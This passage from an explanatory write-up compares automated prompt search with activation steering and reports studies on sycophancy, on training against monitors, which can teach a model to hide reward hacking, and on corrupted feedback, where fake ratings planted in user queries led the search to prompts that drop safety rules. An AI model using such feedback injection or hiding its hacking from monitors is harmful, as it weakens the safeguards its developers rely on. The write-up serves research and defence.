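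One reader also argued that the method avoids a common danger of training against a monitor, which is that the model learns to hide its behaviour. In a prompt search, the proposer needs clear text to improve the target's score, so the search rewards openness. This holds only if the search doesn't penalise prompts for mentioning exploits. If it rejected every prompt that described a hack, it would start to select phrases that cause hacking without describing it, like the ones that survived Biddulph and Carroll's editing.

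Another reader compared the method to imitative generalisation, an earlier proposal for handling questions that people can't answer themselves. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* explains that a model trained only on questions people can answer may learn to give human-like answers to other questions, even when it could give more accurate ones.

### Prompts compared with activation steering

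Someone who has access to a model's weights can also change its behaviour by activation steering. This means adding a vector $v$ to the model's internal state $h$ while it writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often find $v$ by comparing the model's internal states when it shows a trait with its states when it doesn't. Like prompting, steering leaves the weights unchanged, but people can't read the vector as they can a prompt.

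Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested steering and prompting on 50 behaviours. They steered an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. The table gives averages for four of their five categories.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
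| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Types of character, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did about as well as prompting on general dispositions but much worse on characters that require particular knowledge or vocabulary. Steered answers were also much less relevant to the question (averaging 44.0, compared with around 80 for prompting) and much less coherent (49.3, compared with about 88). Bas and Novak tried a wide range of steering strengths, and quality fell sharply at the high end, so a well-chosen strength might do less harm.

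Bas and Novak did not search for prompts but used one handwritten template for every behaviour, "You are" followed by a description of the character. A search might have found better prompts, especially since SPRIG's search for prompts that improve accuracy tended to discard sentences that assign a role. Bas and Novak list fine-tuning as a third method but report no results for it.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a behaviour closer to the shop's needs. They asked two small models questions from TruthfulQA, then expressed doubt about each answer ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?"). They measured sycophancy as the share of right answers that the model abandoned. They compared steering in a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, with a handwritten system prompt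 telling the model to stay truthful and not to agree blindly. All figures are percentages.

| | No change | Handwritten prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3: right at first | 52.4 | 62.8 | 54.8 |
| Gemma 3: right after the user's doubt | 42.6 | 48.1 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 3: right answers abandoned | 40.7 | 40.7 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.2: right at first | 51.8 | 58.5 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.2: right after the user's doubt | 37.2 | 48.2 | 49.3 |
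| Llama 3.2: right answers abandoned | 51.7 | 37.5 | 25.0 |

Steering reduced sycophancy more than the prompt did on both models. But the prompt did better on first answers, and on Llama its accuracy after the user expressed doubt was only about one point lower than steering's. A shop that cared most about its customers' first questions would choose the prompt, so the choice of score matters here too. Part of steering's effect on Llama may not depend on the particular vectors used, since adding random vectors to the same kind of component also lowered the abandonment rate, from 51.7% to 42.7%.

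The comparison was uneven because Genadi and colleagues tried many combinations of heads and strengths for steering but only one prompt. The result shows that steering can beat a reasonable first attempt at an instruction, but it doesn't settle which method is better.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) found that steering doesn't always need a vector made for the purpose. The researchers used ready-made vectors for roles such as a sceptic and a judge to make two models less likely to side with a user's opinion on philosophical questions. On average, three such roles achieved 68% of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector on a Gemma model and 98% on a Qwen model, though random vectors also had some effect on Qwen. The study had no prompt baseline, so it doesn't show whether telling the model to be a sceptic would have worked as well.

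None of these three studies compared a prompt found by search with steering. The closest comparison with fine-tuning is Biddulph and Carroll's, in which reinforcement learning reached a higher reward than any prompt in two of three tasks. Those rewards were flawed, so the higher reward doesn't mean better behaviour. Steering may not be an option for the shop anyway, because it requires a model whose internal states the shop can change.

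### Corrupted feedback

The flaws in the scores so far were accidents or parts of an experiment, but someone could also corrupt the feedback on purpose. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied this with TextGrad in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* GPT-4.1 was both proposer and target, and the search started from "You are a helpful assistant." In most of the experiments, all the training queries were harmful requests. The share of harmful answers on 300 other requests started at 7% or 8%, and the table shows the largest rise above that level during each search.

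| Feedback | Change in harmful answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A helpfulness score | -2 |
| A correctness score | +18 |
| A harmfulness score presented as helpfulness | +48 |
| A helpfulness score, with fake ratings inside the queries | +23 |
| The same, with the limits of each query marked | +7 |

With the helpfulness score, the search made the model slightly safer, because the proposer soon wrote prompts telling the model to refuse harmful requests. Switching to a correctness score made the model much less safe, without any tampering. The correctness score seems to have given less weight to safety, so the search was less likely to preserve it. A developer could therefore make a model less safe by accident, without an attacker.

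Replacing the score did the most damage, but an attacker would need control of the scoring system to do it. Putting fake ratings inside the queries requires much less access. A customer of the shop could write something that looks like a rating in an ordinary message, and the proposer might treat it as real feedback. When only a tenth of the queries were harmful, the effect was weaker, with a rise of 10 points.

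Zhao and colleagues tested a defence that marks where each query begins and ends, so the proposer can tell a user's text from the real feedback. This cut the rise from 23 points to 7 without lowering the helpfulness score. The defence only partly solved the problem, but it is easy enough to add that any search on customers' messages should probably include it. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

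Reading the final prompt would have helped in some of these cases. One prompt found using the false harmfulness score openly told the model to ignore its safety rules, which the shop would notice at once. Fake ratings led to a milder prompt that asked the model to minimise refusals, and a busy employee could easily mistake this for good customer service.
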